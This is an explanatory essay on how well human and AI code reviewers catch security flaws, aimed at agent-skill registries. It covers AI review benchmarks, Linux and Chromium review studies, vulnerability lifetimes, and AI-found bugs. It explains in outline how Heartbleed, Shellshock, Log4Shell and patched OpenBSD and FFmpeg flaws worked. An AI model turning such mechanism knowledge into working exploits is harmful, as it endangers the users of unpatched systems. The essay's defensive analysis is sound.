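Newer models do considerably better. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 flaws in nine large projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Grok 4.6 found 78.1 percent. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5 each found between 74 and 77 percent, too close to Grok's score to rank the four. The weakest model, MiniMax M3, found 32.5 percent. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and missed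 four that the older model had found.

The scoring counted a flaw as found only if the model correctly explained its cause. In 68 percent of the misses, the model had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but had given the wrong explanation. A developer who follows up such a report might find the real problem, or might fix the wrong thing and leave the flaw in place.

The eight models also tended to miss the same flaws. Of the 265 flaws, 23 were missed by all eight, far more than if their mistakes had been independent. On average, the models found nearly three in four memory errors but only about half of the logic errors. If a skill that deletes the wrong table contains an error, the error is one of logic.

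Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, also judged which explanations were right. Yang and colleagues checked its verdicts against those of a second model, and the two agreed on 96.9 percent of the reports that contained any findings. Opus's own results changed on only seven tasks when it replaced the second model as judge, so bias towards its own explanations is unlikely to explain much of its score.

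### The cost in false alarms

A reviewer could reach a detection rate of 100 percent by flagging everything, so these figures need to be read with a false alarm rate. Neither AI evaluation measured one. False alarms are hard to count because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program, so a finding that matches no known flaw may still be correct.

The results give some indication of how much a developer would have to read. For the four best models in the larger test, the first finding in the report identified the target flaw about half the time. Yang and colleagues also gave the models versions of the code in which the flaw had been repaired. Grok's average number of findings fell by only 4 percent after the repair, and Opus's by 13 percent. These figures don't give a false alarm rate, because some of the remaining findings may have been real problems elsewhere in the code.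 Others may have described the flaw that was no longer there, since the models often wrote nearly identical findings for the two versions.

A security plugin from OpenAI lowered GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate by 8.3 points, mainly because the model more often reported nothing. A security system from Anthropic raised Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it produced more findings and cost about ten times the typical amount. It caught six of the flaws that all eight models had missed without it, and each of those six reports contained more than a dozen findings. Similarly, human reviewers in the 2013 experiment who found more real flaws also reported more false ones.

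*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study in which 17 professional developers used an AI security plugin on their own production code. Only 18 percent of its alerts were useful without significant problems. The plugin relied partly on GPT-4, an older model, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems.

A more recent test, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when given more elaborate instructions. The test concerned correctness, not security, but it gives reason to doubt that a longer prompt always makes a model a more careful reviewer.

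Each false alarm in a registry takes up a volunteer's time or blocks an honest author. If an AI reviewer comments on nearly every skill, users will also learn to ignore its comments, including warnings about skills that could delete their database.

### From Java exercises to agent skills

The short tasks in the experiments are less of a problem for this comparison than they might seem, because a person can read a typical skill in one sitting. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of 31,132 skills, reports an average length of 287 lines, roughly twice that of the Java code the volunteers reviewed. However, the outside software that a skill uses may be far longer.

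Like community reviewers, the participants in both experiments by Braz and colleagues faced no liability for mistakes. However, the 2021 experiment excluded people who had skipped or skimmed the review, while a registry may count a skimmed approval like any other. Braz and colleagues point out that people may also pay closer attention to projects they work on, because more is at stake. For a stranger's skill in a public registry, the exclusion of careless reviewers probably matters more, so the experimental rates would overstate how many vulnerabilities reviewers find there.

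In the invented registry from the first section, reviewers caught 75 percent of the flawed skills, and about one in 187 approved skills was still flawed. If they caught only 21 percent, as the volunteers did with the unchecked number, and still rejected 5 percent of the sound skills, they would approve 16 of the 20 flawed skills. About one in 59 approved skills would then be flawed, compared with one in 50 with no review at all.

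The experiments also used flaws that nobody had tried to hide. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) summarises an industry meeting on software supply chains, where practitioners said that human review was the usual way to look for malicious changes because there was no reliable automated method, but considered it error-prone. They noted that a change can look harmless alone and become harmful in combination with others. An attacker can also choose the kind of flaw and avoid well-known ones. Crude attacks, such as an instruction to post the user's password to an unknown website, may be easier to catch than honest mistakes. For careful attacks, the detection rates in these experiments are more likely to be too high than too low.

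The largest difference is that most skills contain no program code. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, 88.5 percent had no scripts. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) looked only at skills for software engineering and found that 13.6 percent included executable code. Scripts are more common in some collections, such as the library described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), where 105 of 163 skills have a folder of scripts and related files. The paper also points out that when a skill contains only documentation, the result is only as reliable as the code the agent writes.

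Suppose the author of the cleanup skill replaces her script with an instruction to delete the unused tables. The agent now writes a new database command each time. It may handle an oddly named table safely in one run and paste the name straight into a command in the next. No reviewer can find that flaw in advance, because the code does not exist during the review.

The reviewer can read the instructions and imagine how they might go wrong, but none of these experiments tested that directly. The closest was the unchecked number, where nothing looked like a known attack and reviewers had to think of a case in which an ordinary value would do harm. About one in five did so unprompted, even with the faulty line in front of them.

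## Do more reviewers mean fewer vulnerabilities? The Linux and Chromium records

In the 2021 experiment, 45 percent of reviewers found the flaw in the code they were given. A registry could respond by asking for more reviewers, since one person may notice what another misses. Open-source developers have long made this argument, and researchers can test it using the records of two large projects, Linux and Chromium.

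### Raymond's claim and Glass's objection

The programmer Eric Raymond put the argument in its best-known form in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), his book on open-source development. He wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, also quotes Raymond's longer version: with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".

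The longer version is less relevant to security than the short one suggests. It includes people who run the software as well as people who read its code. Users are good at noticing ordinary bugs because the program crashes or gives a wrong answer. But a vulnerability usually causes no trouble until an attacker exploits it, so even a million users may never report it.

Supporters of open source used the law as a security argument anyway. In 2006, Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"* quoted a paper commissioned by Red Hat, a company that sells a version of Linux, which described the benefit of many eyeballs as something people "instinctively know to be true". Microsoft, which competed with Linux, replied that the claim is probably true if qualified people inspect all of the code to find and fix security problems, a reasonable condition that excludes most potential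 reviewers.

Robert Glass called the law a fallacy in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003), because it lacked supporting evidence and because research indicated that the number of bugs found does not grow in proportion to the number of reviewers. He put the useful maximum at two to four reviewers, after which each extra reviewer finds new bugs at a much lower rate.

### The arithmetic of several reviewers

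If n reviewers work independently and each finds a given flaw with probability d, all of them miss it with probability (1 − d)^n, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − d)^n. With five reviewers and d = 0.45, that probability is 1 − 0.55^5, or about 0.95.

This calculation assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half of the flaws have a d of 0.8 and half have a d of 0.1. The average is still 0.45, but the results for a group are much worse. The figures in both columns of this table are illustrative.

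| Independent reviewers | Found if every flaw has d = 0.45 | Found if half have d = 0.8 and half d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 83% | 63% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 83% |
| 22 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Three reviewers find nearly all of the easy flaws, so any new flaws that later reviewers find are mostly hard ones. Reaching 95 percent takes 22 reviewers, compared with five under the simple formula. Any variation in difficulty around the same average increases the number of reviewers needed, so the simple formula gives the best case. If nobody in the group knows enough to recognise a certain flaw, its d is zero and extra reviewers do not help.

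The experiment's figures show a similar gap. At the detection rates Braz and colleagues measured, at least one of five independent reviewers would find the SQL injection more than 99 percent of the time, but the unchecked number 69 percent of the time.

Glass's point about diminishing returns holds even in the simple case, where the fifth reviewer adds only about four percentage points. But this doesn't refute Raymond, who said "enough" eyeballs without giving a number. The hard flaws are a bigger problem for his claim, because finding them may take far more people than will ever read a typical agent tool.

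Reviewers are also not independent, because they learn from the same textbooks and tend to miss the same flaws. The AI reviewers in the previous section give an idea of how much this can matter. All eight missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the four best models alone would have jointly missed about one.

### People who changed the Linux kernel

Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Linus's law on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, using the version in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They compared the law with the opposite theory, that a file can have "too many cooks in the kitchen".

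Meneely's dissertation covers 10,454 kernel files that 557 developers changed in about the 16 months before the release. Meneely counts a file as vulnerable if developers later patched it for a vulnerability reported between 2005 and 2010. About 3 percent of the files met that definition.

On average, 5.0 developers had changed each vulnerable file, compared with 2.2 for each other file. Meneely found the same pattern in two other projects, the programming language PHP and the network analysis program Wireshark. Williams (2020) reports that files changed by six or more developers were four times as likely to have a vulnerability.

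However, these figures count people who changed a file, so they may leave out some of its reviewers. Each additional author could catch mistakes but could also introduce them. The vulnerable files had also been changed more often, an average of 14.2 times each, compared with 4.0 for the rest. If every change carried the same small risk, the files with more changes would have more vulnerabilities however many people worked on them.

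Another of Meneely's results fits Raymond's view better. He mapped which developers had worked on the same files in the same month, and found that vulnerable files tended to be worked on by groups who otherwise had little contact. He takes this as support for bringing the groups together to share their perspectives. In an agent registry, the author of a skill and its reviewers may have no contact.

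### People who reviewed Chromium

In 2014, Meneely and seven colleagues published a study that did count reviewers. According to the abstract in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* list, they analysed 159,254 code reviews in the Chromium browser project and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size.

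The reviewers' backgrounds mattered too. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of vulnerability fixes.

Thompson suggests that the first result may be evidence of "bystander apathy", in which each reviewer leaves the careful reading to someone else. This could make a larger group worse than a smaller one. Suppose two careful reviewers each have a 45 percent chance of finding a flaw. Together they will find it 70 percent of the time. If five reviewers each relax and their individual chance falls to 15 percent, they will find it only 56 percent of the time. People in open source recognise the problem. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) quotes Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, on some famous missed flaws: "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking".

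### Risky files attract reviewers

A simpler explanation for the Chromium result is that developers know some files are dangerous, such as those that handle data from unknown websites, and ask more people to check them. Statisticians call this confounding, because a file's danger affects both the number of reviewers and the number of vulnerabilities.

Suppose 40 percent of a project's risky files and 4 percent of its simple files contain a vulnerability before review. The project assigns five reviewers to each risky file, and they catch 70 percent of the vulnerabilities. It assigns two to each simple file, and they catch 50 percent. After review, 12 percent of the risky files and 2 percent of the simple files are still vulnerable. The files with five reviewers are six times as likely to be vulnerable as the files with two, even though the larger groups caught a larger share of the vulnerabilities.

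Accounting for file size removes only part of this problem, since a short file that checks passwords can be riskier than a long one that draws icons. The counts may also be biased, because researchers can count only the vulnerabilities that somebody found, and people may search harder in important files. Meneely calls files with no known vulnerability "neutral" for this reason.

These correlations therefore do not show whether extra reviewers help or do harm. A registry that wants to count approvals as assurance needs evidence that extra reviewers help.

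The finding about security experience is harder to explain this way. If Chromium's developers called in security-experienced reviewers for the riskiest files, those files should have looked worse than average, but they looked better. There could be other explanations, for example that these reviewers worked on files where earlier fixes had already removed the worst flaws. Still, the study offers better evidence for choosing reviewers by their security experience than for adding more of them.

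### Flaws that reviewers caught and missed

One way to reduce the confounding is to study only flawed changes and ask why reviewers caught some flaws and missed others. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) did this for Chromium OS, an operating system related to the browser, in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews*. They compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one.

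To find the catches, they searched the comments on 404,878 reviews for 105 security-related words and then read the promising ones by hand. To find the misses, they started from security bugs that developers had later fixed, and traced each one back to the changes that had introduced it. Because they collected the two groups separately, 516 out of 890 is not a detection rate. The kinds of flaw in the two groups were very different:

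| Kind of flaw | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a block of memory | 65 | 17 |
| Weak control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
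| Failure to check that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues explain that reviewers tend to catch flaws visible in a few lines and miss those that require running the code or understanding how distant parts of it fit together. In the earlier arithmetic, d varies a great deal from one kind of flaw to another.

The search method probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers searched for words such as "race", "overflow" and "deadlock", so they were more likely to find catches of those kinds. Misses entered the data only if somebody later discovered them, and some kinds may stay hidden longer. But these biases are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 53 to 0 against 3 to 62.

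The pattern is discouraging for agent tools because the cleanup skill's main danger, that it may delete something it shouldn't, is closer to weak access control than to a memory calculation error.

### The number of reviewers, and what mattered more

Paul and colleagues also tested which features of a review predicted whether reviewers would catch a flaw. The strongest predictor was the number of directories the change touched. Reviewers were more likely to miss the flaw when the change touched more directories. The odds of catching it were 4.55 times as high if the change was a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers are more alert when they know something has already gone wrong. Reviewers were also more likely to catch the flaw if the review was longer or if they had often worked with the author.

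Reviewers were more likely to catch a flaw in a file if they had done a larger share of its earlier reviews, but less likely if they had done more reviews overall. Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to find security flaws. The experiments in the previous section also found no significant benefit from general experience.

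Having more reviewers did not significantly change the odds of catching a vulnerability. Each additional reviewer was associated with 4 percent higher odds, which could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the plausible range between 13 percent lower and 25 percent higher.

If reviewers worked independently and every flaw had a d of 0.45, going from two reviewers to three would more than double the odds of a catch, from 2.3 to 5.0. The Chromium OS figures are hard to reconcile with this simple formula. They are compatible with a modest benefit, such as the 27 percent increase in the illustration with easy and hard flaws, which is close to the top of the plausible range. Some confounding may remain, since developers may invite more people to review changes that are hard to understand.

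### Evidence that review helps

The 516 catches are evidence in favour of review. Paul and colleagues adapted their method from a 2014 study of vulnerable code changes led by Amiangshu Bosu, one of the three researchers. They also cite that study as evidence that peer review can be very effective at identifying vulnerabilities. They counted a catch only if a reviewer raised the problem, the researchers agreed that the code looked vulnerable, and the code's author accepted the point or made the change. Confounding cannot explain away a flaw that a reviewer pointed out and the code's author then fixed. Review removed these flaws before later testing, which might have caught some of them.

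The search found catches in about one review in 785, but the true rate must be higher because the search would have missed comments that used other words.

di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016), in *A security perspective on code review*, offer some support for larger groups. They examined 71 Chromium reviews that had caught a security flaw, and 39 of them (55 percent) involved more than two reviewers. They conclude that having more than two is advisable. But they do not report how many reviewers took part when a flaw was missed. If 55 percent of those reviews also had more than two, the extra people made no visible difference.

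The breakdown of who found each flaw is more persuasive. An optional reviewer, whom someone had added or who had joined spontaneously, found the flaw in seven of the 71 cases, and a security expert called in by another reviewer found it in three. Chromium's rules did not require any of these people to take part, and some of the ten flaws would probably have got through without them.

### Some review compared with none

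The largest study, *Code review regression analysis of open source GitHub projects* (Thompson and Wagner, 2017), compared whole projects. It used a random sample of 5,000 from 48,612 GitHub projects with at least a little activity. Thompson's dissertation, which expands on the study, analyses the 2,881 projects left after he removed unsuitable ones.

Thompson looked separately at how many pull requests went unreviewed and how many people typically commented on a pull request. He controlled for each project's size, age, popularity, number of contributors and several other features. Ten more unreviewed pull requests were associated with 1.7 percent more reported security bugs. The number of commenters had no significant relationship with security bugs.

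The first effect is small, especially since the median project had merged only two pull requests without review. The second result is limited because the typical pull request had no more than one commenter in at least three-quarters of the projects. The study therefore mostly compares one commenter with none, and cannot show whether five reviewers are better than two.

Thompson also counted a change as reviewed if a second person had only merged it, so some of the "reviewed" code may have had no real inspection. There were too many reported issues to read (464,280), so Thompson used a machine-learning model to estimate how many concerned security. In tests on projects where security bugs were a small share of all issues, the model's average error was 1.4 percentage points, which is large relative to the estimated share across the sample, about 4.5 percent. Thompson argues that these errors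 should be unrelated to how a project reviews code, in which case they would make a real relationship harder to detect but would not create a false one.

He also studied 102 projects that had gone from reviewing less than a quarter of their changes to reviewing between half and three-quarters, and compared them with 1,576 that had continued to review little. For a project with 50 earlier security bugs, his model predicts about 21 later ones if it increased review and 34 if it didn't. But for a project with 10 earlier bugs, it predicts 13 later ones with increased review and 9 without. The two predictions are equal at about 29 earlier bugs, roughly twice the average for these projects.

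This does not establish that review made the less troubled projects less secure, because projects chose whether to adopt it. Thompson also warns that the comparison group may include projects that were becoming less active, which would make review look worse than it is. However, the average number of changes fell by 15 percent in projects that adopted review and 13 percent in those that did not, so a difference in activity may not be the whole explanation. Another 42 projects went further and reviewed at least three-quarters of their changes, but Thompson found no significant effect on their security bugs, perhaps because there were so few such projects.

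Thompson also describes earlier work by McIntosh and colleagues on the Qt, VTK and ITK projects. They found fewer defects after release where more changes had been reviewed and where there had been more discussion. Their study covered defects of all kinds, not vulnerabilities specifically.

### Counting approvals in a registry

The evidence that some review is better than none is stronger than the evidence that many reviewers are better than a few. This matters when a registry has to divide a limited number of volunteers among its tools. Suppose it has 1,000 tools with one flaw each and enough volunteers for 1,000 reviews. With the mixture of easy and hard flaws described earlier, one review per tool would find 450 flaws, while five reviews for each of 200 tools would find only 141. Spreading the reviews out finds the most flaws across the registry, but a single review is little assurance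 to someone about to give a tool access to a database.

How a registry combines the verdicts also matters. The formula applies only if a single objection stops a tool. Under that rule, if each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound tools, five independent reviewers will together block about 23 percent of them. A majority vote would block fewer sound tools, but it would also miss more flaws. If each reviewer has a 45 percent chance of finding a flaw, at least three out of five will find it only 41 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than one reviewer. A tool with a badge that says "approved by four out of five reviewers" may therefore have a flaw that the fifth reviewer found.

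AI models could supply far more reviewers than any community can. Open Source Security (2026) points out that few people ever found and reported vulnerabilities, and that models may change this. It predicts that reporting and coordinating the new findings will be the harder job, which was already far more work than finding the flaws. Adding models that all miss the same flaws will also help less than adding reviewers who miss different ones.

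For the cleanup skill, a third or fourth general reviewer would probably add little. A registry would do better to find one person who has fixed accidental deletions before, give them enough time, and ask them what the skill could delete by mistake. Their objection should block approval even if every other reviewer approves.

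## Heartbleed, Shellshock and Log4Shell, flaws that stayed for years in widely used code

The Linux and Chromium records cover thousands of files but contain little detail about any single review. Famous flaws are better documented. Heartbleed, Shellshock and Log4Shell each affected software that ran on a large share of the world's servers, and went unnoticed for two to 25 years although anyone could read the code.

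### Heartbleed's missing length check

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In 2011, the developer Robin Seggelmann wrote a feature for it called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short piece of data and states its length, and the second sends the same data back.

Seggelmann's code did not check the stated length. Suppose an attacker sends one byte and claims to have sent 64,000. The server copies that byte and whatever lies next to it in memory, and returns all 64,000 bytes. The software company Synopsys explains that attackers could repeat the request as often as they liked. The memory might contain passwords, credit card numbers or the server's secret keys. The fix was to ignore any message that claimed to be longer than it was.

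In an April 2014 newspaper interview (Grubb, *Man who introduced serious 'Heartbleed' security flaw denies he inserted it deliberately*), Seggelmann called the error "quite trivial" and said that the reviewer had apparently missed it too. OpenSSL's logs list Stephen Henson as the reviewer. Both men were well qualified. Seggelmann had co-written the published standard for the heartbeat, and Henson was the only person who worked on OpenSSL full time. The Register (2014) suggests that perhaps nobody else studied the change. The cleanup skill in the earlier example had two approvers, compared with the one reviewer listed for this change.

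Henson added the code containing the Heartbleed flaw to OpenSSL on 31 December 2011, and the project released it in March 2012. The project disclosed and fixed the flaw on 7 April 2014. By one estimate, about half a million secure web servers, roughly 17 percent of the total, were vulnerable at that time.

Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw by auditing OpenSSL's source code. The Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently soon afterwards, while working on its security-testing tools. Mehta's audit shows that a person could find the flaw by reading the code. He may have found what Henson missed because he was looking for vulnerabilities, while Henson was deciding whether to accept a new feature. A similar difference in instructions mattered a great deal in the experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues.

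### The people and money behind OpenSSL

OpenSSL had 429,699 lines of code, according to The Register. Henson and three other core volunteers approved well over half of the changes to it. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, which would pay for about 20 hours of a good programmer's time by Communications of the ACM's estimate.

That comparison makes OpenSSL look poorer than it was. Its foundation also sold consulting at $250 an hour, although its revenue never reached $1 million in a year. But clients mostly paid for new features or help with government certification, which didn't lead to much review of the existing code. Steve Marquess, who raised the foundation's money, said it also had about $100,000 of signed contracts that no qualified developer had time to do. Expert reviewers would therefore have been hard to find quickly even with more money. According to Portside, Marquess also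 said that OpenSSL had never had a security audit.

On 24 April 2014, after Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for open-source projects on which much of the internet depends. Thirteen companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative agreed to sponsor two full-time OpenSSL developers and spent $95,000 on an audit of the code. This was a sensible response, but it differed from community review because companies that had used OpenSSL for free were now paying particular people to read it.

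### Shellshock, a feature older than the web

Bash is a program that runs typed commands on Linux and similar systems. In 1989, its developers let one copy of Bash pass functions to another through environment variables, which are named pieces of text that programs hand to each other. When Bash started, it loaded any functions it found in these variables. Because of a bug, it also ran any commands that came after a function.

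In 1989 this hardly mattered, because people mostly set these variables on their own machines. After the web arrived, many web servers copied details of each visitor's request into environment variables and started Bash, so a visitor could add a command to the request and the server would run it. Stéphane Chazelas, a software developer, reported the problem in September 2014. It became public on 24 September, 25 years after the flaw entered the code.

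A reader in 1989 could have recognized the Shellshock flaw only by imagining a use for Bash that did not exist yet. Later readers had little reason to revisit an obscure feature that worked, and one volunteer, Chet Ramey, did most of the maintenance. Once the flaw was public, security researchers read that part of Bash and within days showed that the first repair was incomplete and found several more flaws nearby.

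### Log4Shell, a feature that worked as intended

Log4j is a Java library that programs use to record events, such as a failed login. In July 2013, a contributor proposed letting it fetch information for its records through JNDI, Java's system for looking things up in directories. The maintainers accepted the proposal and released the feature that September.

Log4j also looked for such instructions in the text it was logging, so an attacker could type a lookup instruction into a login form or a chat window. When the program logged the text, Log4j contacted the attacker's server and could run code from it. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the flaw to the maintainers in November 2021, and it became public on 9 December, more than eight years after the feature entered the code.

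The code for the JNDI feature matched its description, so a reviewer comparing the two would not have found an error like Seggelmann's. The feature was dangerous because Log4j interpreted logged text and Java could load code from elsewhere. Researchers had described attacks through JNDI at the Black Hat security conference in 2016, so for five years someone reading the code could have known enough to recognize the danger.

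Log4Shell is the closest of the three to the cleanup skill, which also does what its description promises.

### Whether the eyeballs were looking

All three programs had far more users than people who read their code. Nobody knows how many people read the flawed lines, but few reviewers are known, and using OpenSSL to visit a bank's website doesn't check OpenSSL's code. Jim Zemlin's defense of Linus's law, that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", therefore has some merit. Raymond likewise said of Heartbleed that "there weren't any eyeballs".

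This reply can easily excuse any failure. According to TechSpot, Seggelmann said that the eventual discovery of Heartbleed showed the power of open source. If finding a flaw proves that review by many people works, and missing one proves only that the reviewers were looking elsewhere, then no flaw could count against the claim.

The claim can be tested again if "looking" is defined by facts that people can establish without knowing whether anyone found a flaw, such as who read which files, for how long and with what question in mind. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and no audit, so it does badly by this standard, and Zemlin's reply is more than an excuse. But his reply doesn't apply to everyone, since Henson did look at the change. Marquess also pointed out that security researchers had examined OpenSSL closely for years, and that finding Heartbleed would have been a triumph for any of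 them.

A narrower claim is still plausible, namely that code has fewer serious flaws if competent people have searched it for them. But this claim doesn't support a tier based on how many people use a tool or could have read its code. To rely on it, a registry has to record these searches, as cargo-vet partly does.

### How long ordinary vulnerabilities last

People remember these cases because they did so much damage, and a flaw found after a week rarely becomes famous. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) gives a fairer picture. It estimates the lifetimes of 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, measured from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it.

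| Project | Average lifetime, years | Median lifetime, years |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Tcpdump | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All vulnerabilities in the study | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Heartbleed lasted about 2.3 years, a third of the OpenSSL average. It was unusual for its severity, and people actually found it rather quickly.

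The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of flaws that last longer than t years is e^(−t/4.1). By this formula, about 57 percent last longer than Heartbleed did and 13 percent last longer than Log4Shell did. Shellshock's 25 years are far beyond the range where the formula fits. The formula also implies a constant chance of discovery of about 22 percent a year, so a flaw that has gone undiscovered for four years is no more likely to be found in the next year than a new one.

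Finding out when a flaw began is difficult. Alexopoulos and colleagues knew the date for 1,171 vulnerabilities and estimated the others from the age of the lines of code around each repair. A single estimate can easily be wrong by two or three years, but the errors largely cancel out in averages. On the known cases, the method overestimated the average by 117 days. More seriously, the study could include only flaws that somebody had found.

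Other methods give similar figures. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) found a median lifetime of 4.18 years for 201 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and two other encryption libraries. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) reports that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, just over four years, but states that its method probably overstates lifetimes.

These figures do not rank the projects by the quality of their review. Lifetimes tend to follow the age of a project's code, so Chromium may do well partly because it is younger. Lifetimes also rose by about 43 days a year over the study period. Alexopoulos and colleagues favour the explanation that new flaws were arriving about as fast as developers fixed old ones. If developers had instead been introducing fewer flaws and working through a backlog, the distribution of lifetimes should have changed shape,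 but it only stretched. They also found that vulnerable code is younger on average than code in general, and that in some projects the gap is widening, so the oldest code may slowly be becoming safer.

### Newer figures for Linux

Ordinary bugs surface much sooner than security flaws. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 Linux bugs of all kinds and found a median lifetime of 0.7 years. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, found a median age of 3.1 to 3.4 years for the vulnerabilities that Linux developers fixed between 2022 and 2025. This fits the earlier point that users notice ordinary bugs far more readily than security holes.

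The contrast is only approximate because Linux now uses the word "vulnerability" broadly. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) explains that the project took over numbering its own vulnerabilities in February 2024 and gives a number to any fix for "a weakness or an unexpected result". Many of the numbered flaws are probably of no use to an attacker.

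Qu also reports that developers found none of the bugs introduced in 2010 within a year, but 69 percent of those introduced in 2022. Much of this difference may come from record-keeping rather than better review and testing. Qu could trace a bug only if the repair carried a tag naming the change that caused it, and Beale shows that such tags were still rare in 2015, so most quick repairs from 2010 would be missing from the data. Undiscovered bugs from 2022 are missing too, and will lower the 69 percent when they are found.

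One of Qu's cases shows why a flaw can remain in code that many people have read. In August 2006, a developer's fix for a fault in the Linux networking code introduced a slow memory leak, which lasted until August 2025. To see the leak, someone had to run a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes, which apparently nobody did in those 19 years.

### Old flaws that an AI model found in 2026

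OpenSSL had few reviewers, so it is a weak test of review by competent people. OpenBSD, a free operating system known mainly for its security, is a better one. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that an Anthropic model had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD.

The flaw was in OpenBSD code from 1998 that handles reports of which parts of a transmission have arrived. The code checked where each reported range ended but not where it began. The missing check was harmless by itself, but an attacker could choose a starting point so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and two conditions that should exclude each other both came out true. OpenBSD then deleted the only item in a list, tried to attach a new item to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash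 it repeatedly.

A reviewer who spotted the missing check could reasonably have dismissed it, because seeing the danger required considering the check together with the overflow and a path through the code that looked impossible. Reviewers in the Chromium OS study by Paul and colleagues also tended to miss flaws that involved distant parts of a program.

The same model found a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many browsers and streaming services use to process video. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536, so that one slice has the same number as the marker. The program then confuses the two and writes outside its allotted memory. The mistake dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues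 do not rate it as critical, and think attackers would struggle to use it for more than a crash.

PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for patches that worked, and that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. Running a line many times reveals little about how it handles values that the tests don't include.

Carlini and colleagues work for the company that makes the model, and they chose which of its findings to describe. At the time, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, so outsiders could check very few. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws are among those patched, and outsiders can check the evidence for them in the code.

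### What the finds say about earlier review

Two old flaws are not enough to calculate a detection rate for human reviewers, because they leave out the flaws that reviewers caught, and OpenBSD's developers may have caught hundreds since 1998. The two flaws do rule out the strongest reading of Linus's law, unless 27 years in a security-focused project is too little attention.

Beale's Linux figures are more informative because they cover the whole kernel. He calculated the rate at which code of each age normally receives fixes, then compared it with the rate in 2026. The rates barely changed from 2018 to 2025. By July to September 2026, code more than six months old was receiving 3.9 times the normal number of fixes, or about three times after allowing for better record-keeping. The median age of the vulnerabilities fixed rose to 4.9 years, and the share more than ten years old rose from about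 16 to 25 percent.

Old code does not get worse if nobody changes it, so the increase must come mostly from better detection. Beale's evidence that AI is responsible is circumstantial but strong. Contributors declared help from AI in 30 percent of the fixes to older code, and fixes by first-time contributors rose from 258 to 3,149 a quarter within a year.

Fixes grew 4.5-fold in the kernel's core areas, which people review and test most heavily, and 3.4-fold in drivers, the code for particular devices. Researchers may have searched the core harder because it matters more, but heavy review had still left many flaws there.

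The four-year average in the lifetime studies covers only the flaws that people had found with the methods of the time. Many of the hardest flaws to find were not yet in the data, so the true lifetimes were probably longer.

### What AI promises for later reviews

Zemlin complained that nobody was looking, and AI models make looking much cheaper. Carlini and colleagues had the model rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain vulnerabilities. They then assigned separate runs to different files, starting with the highest-ranked, and specifically instructed the model to find a vulnerability in each run. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. A registry could pay for a similar search and publish what the search covered, which would be better evidence than a count of approvals.

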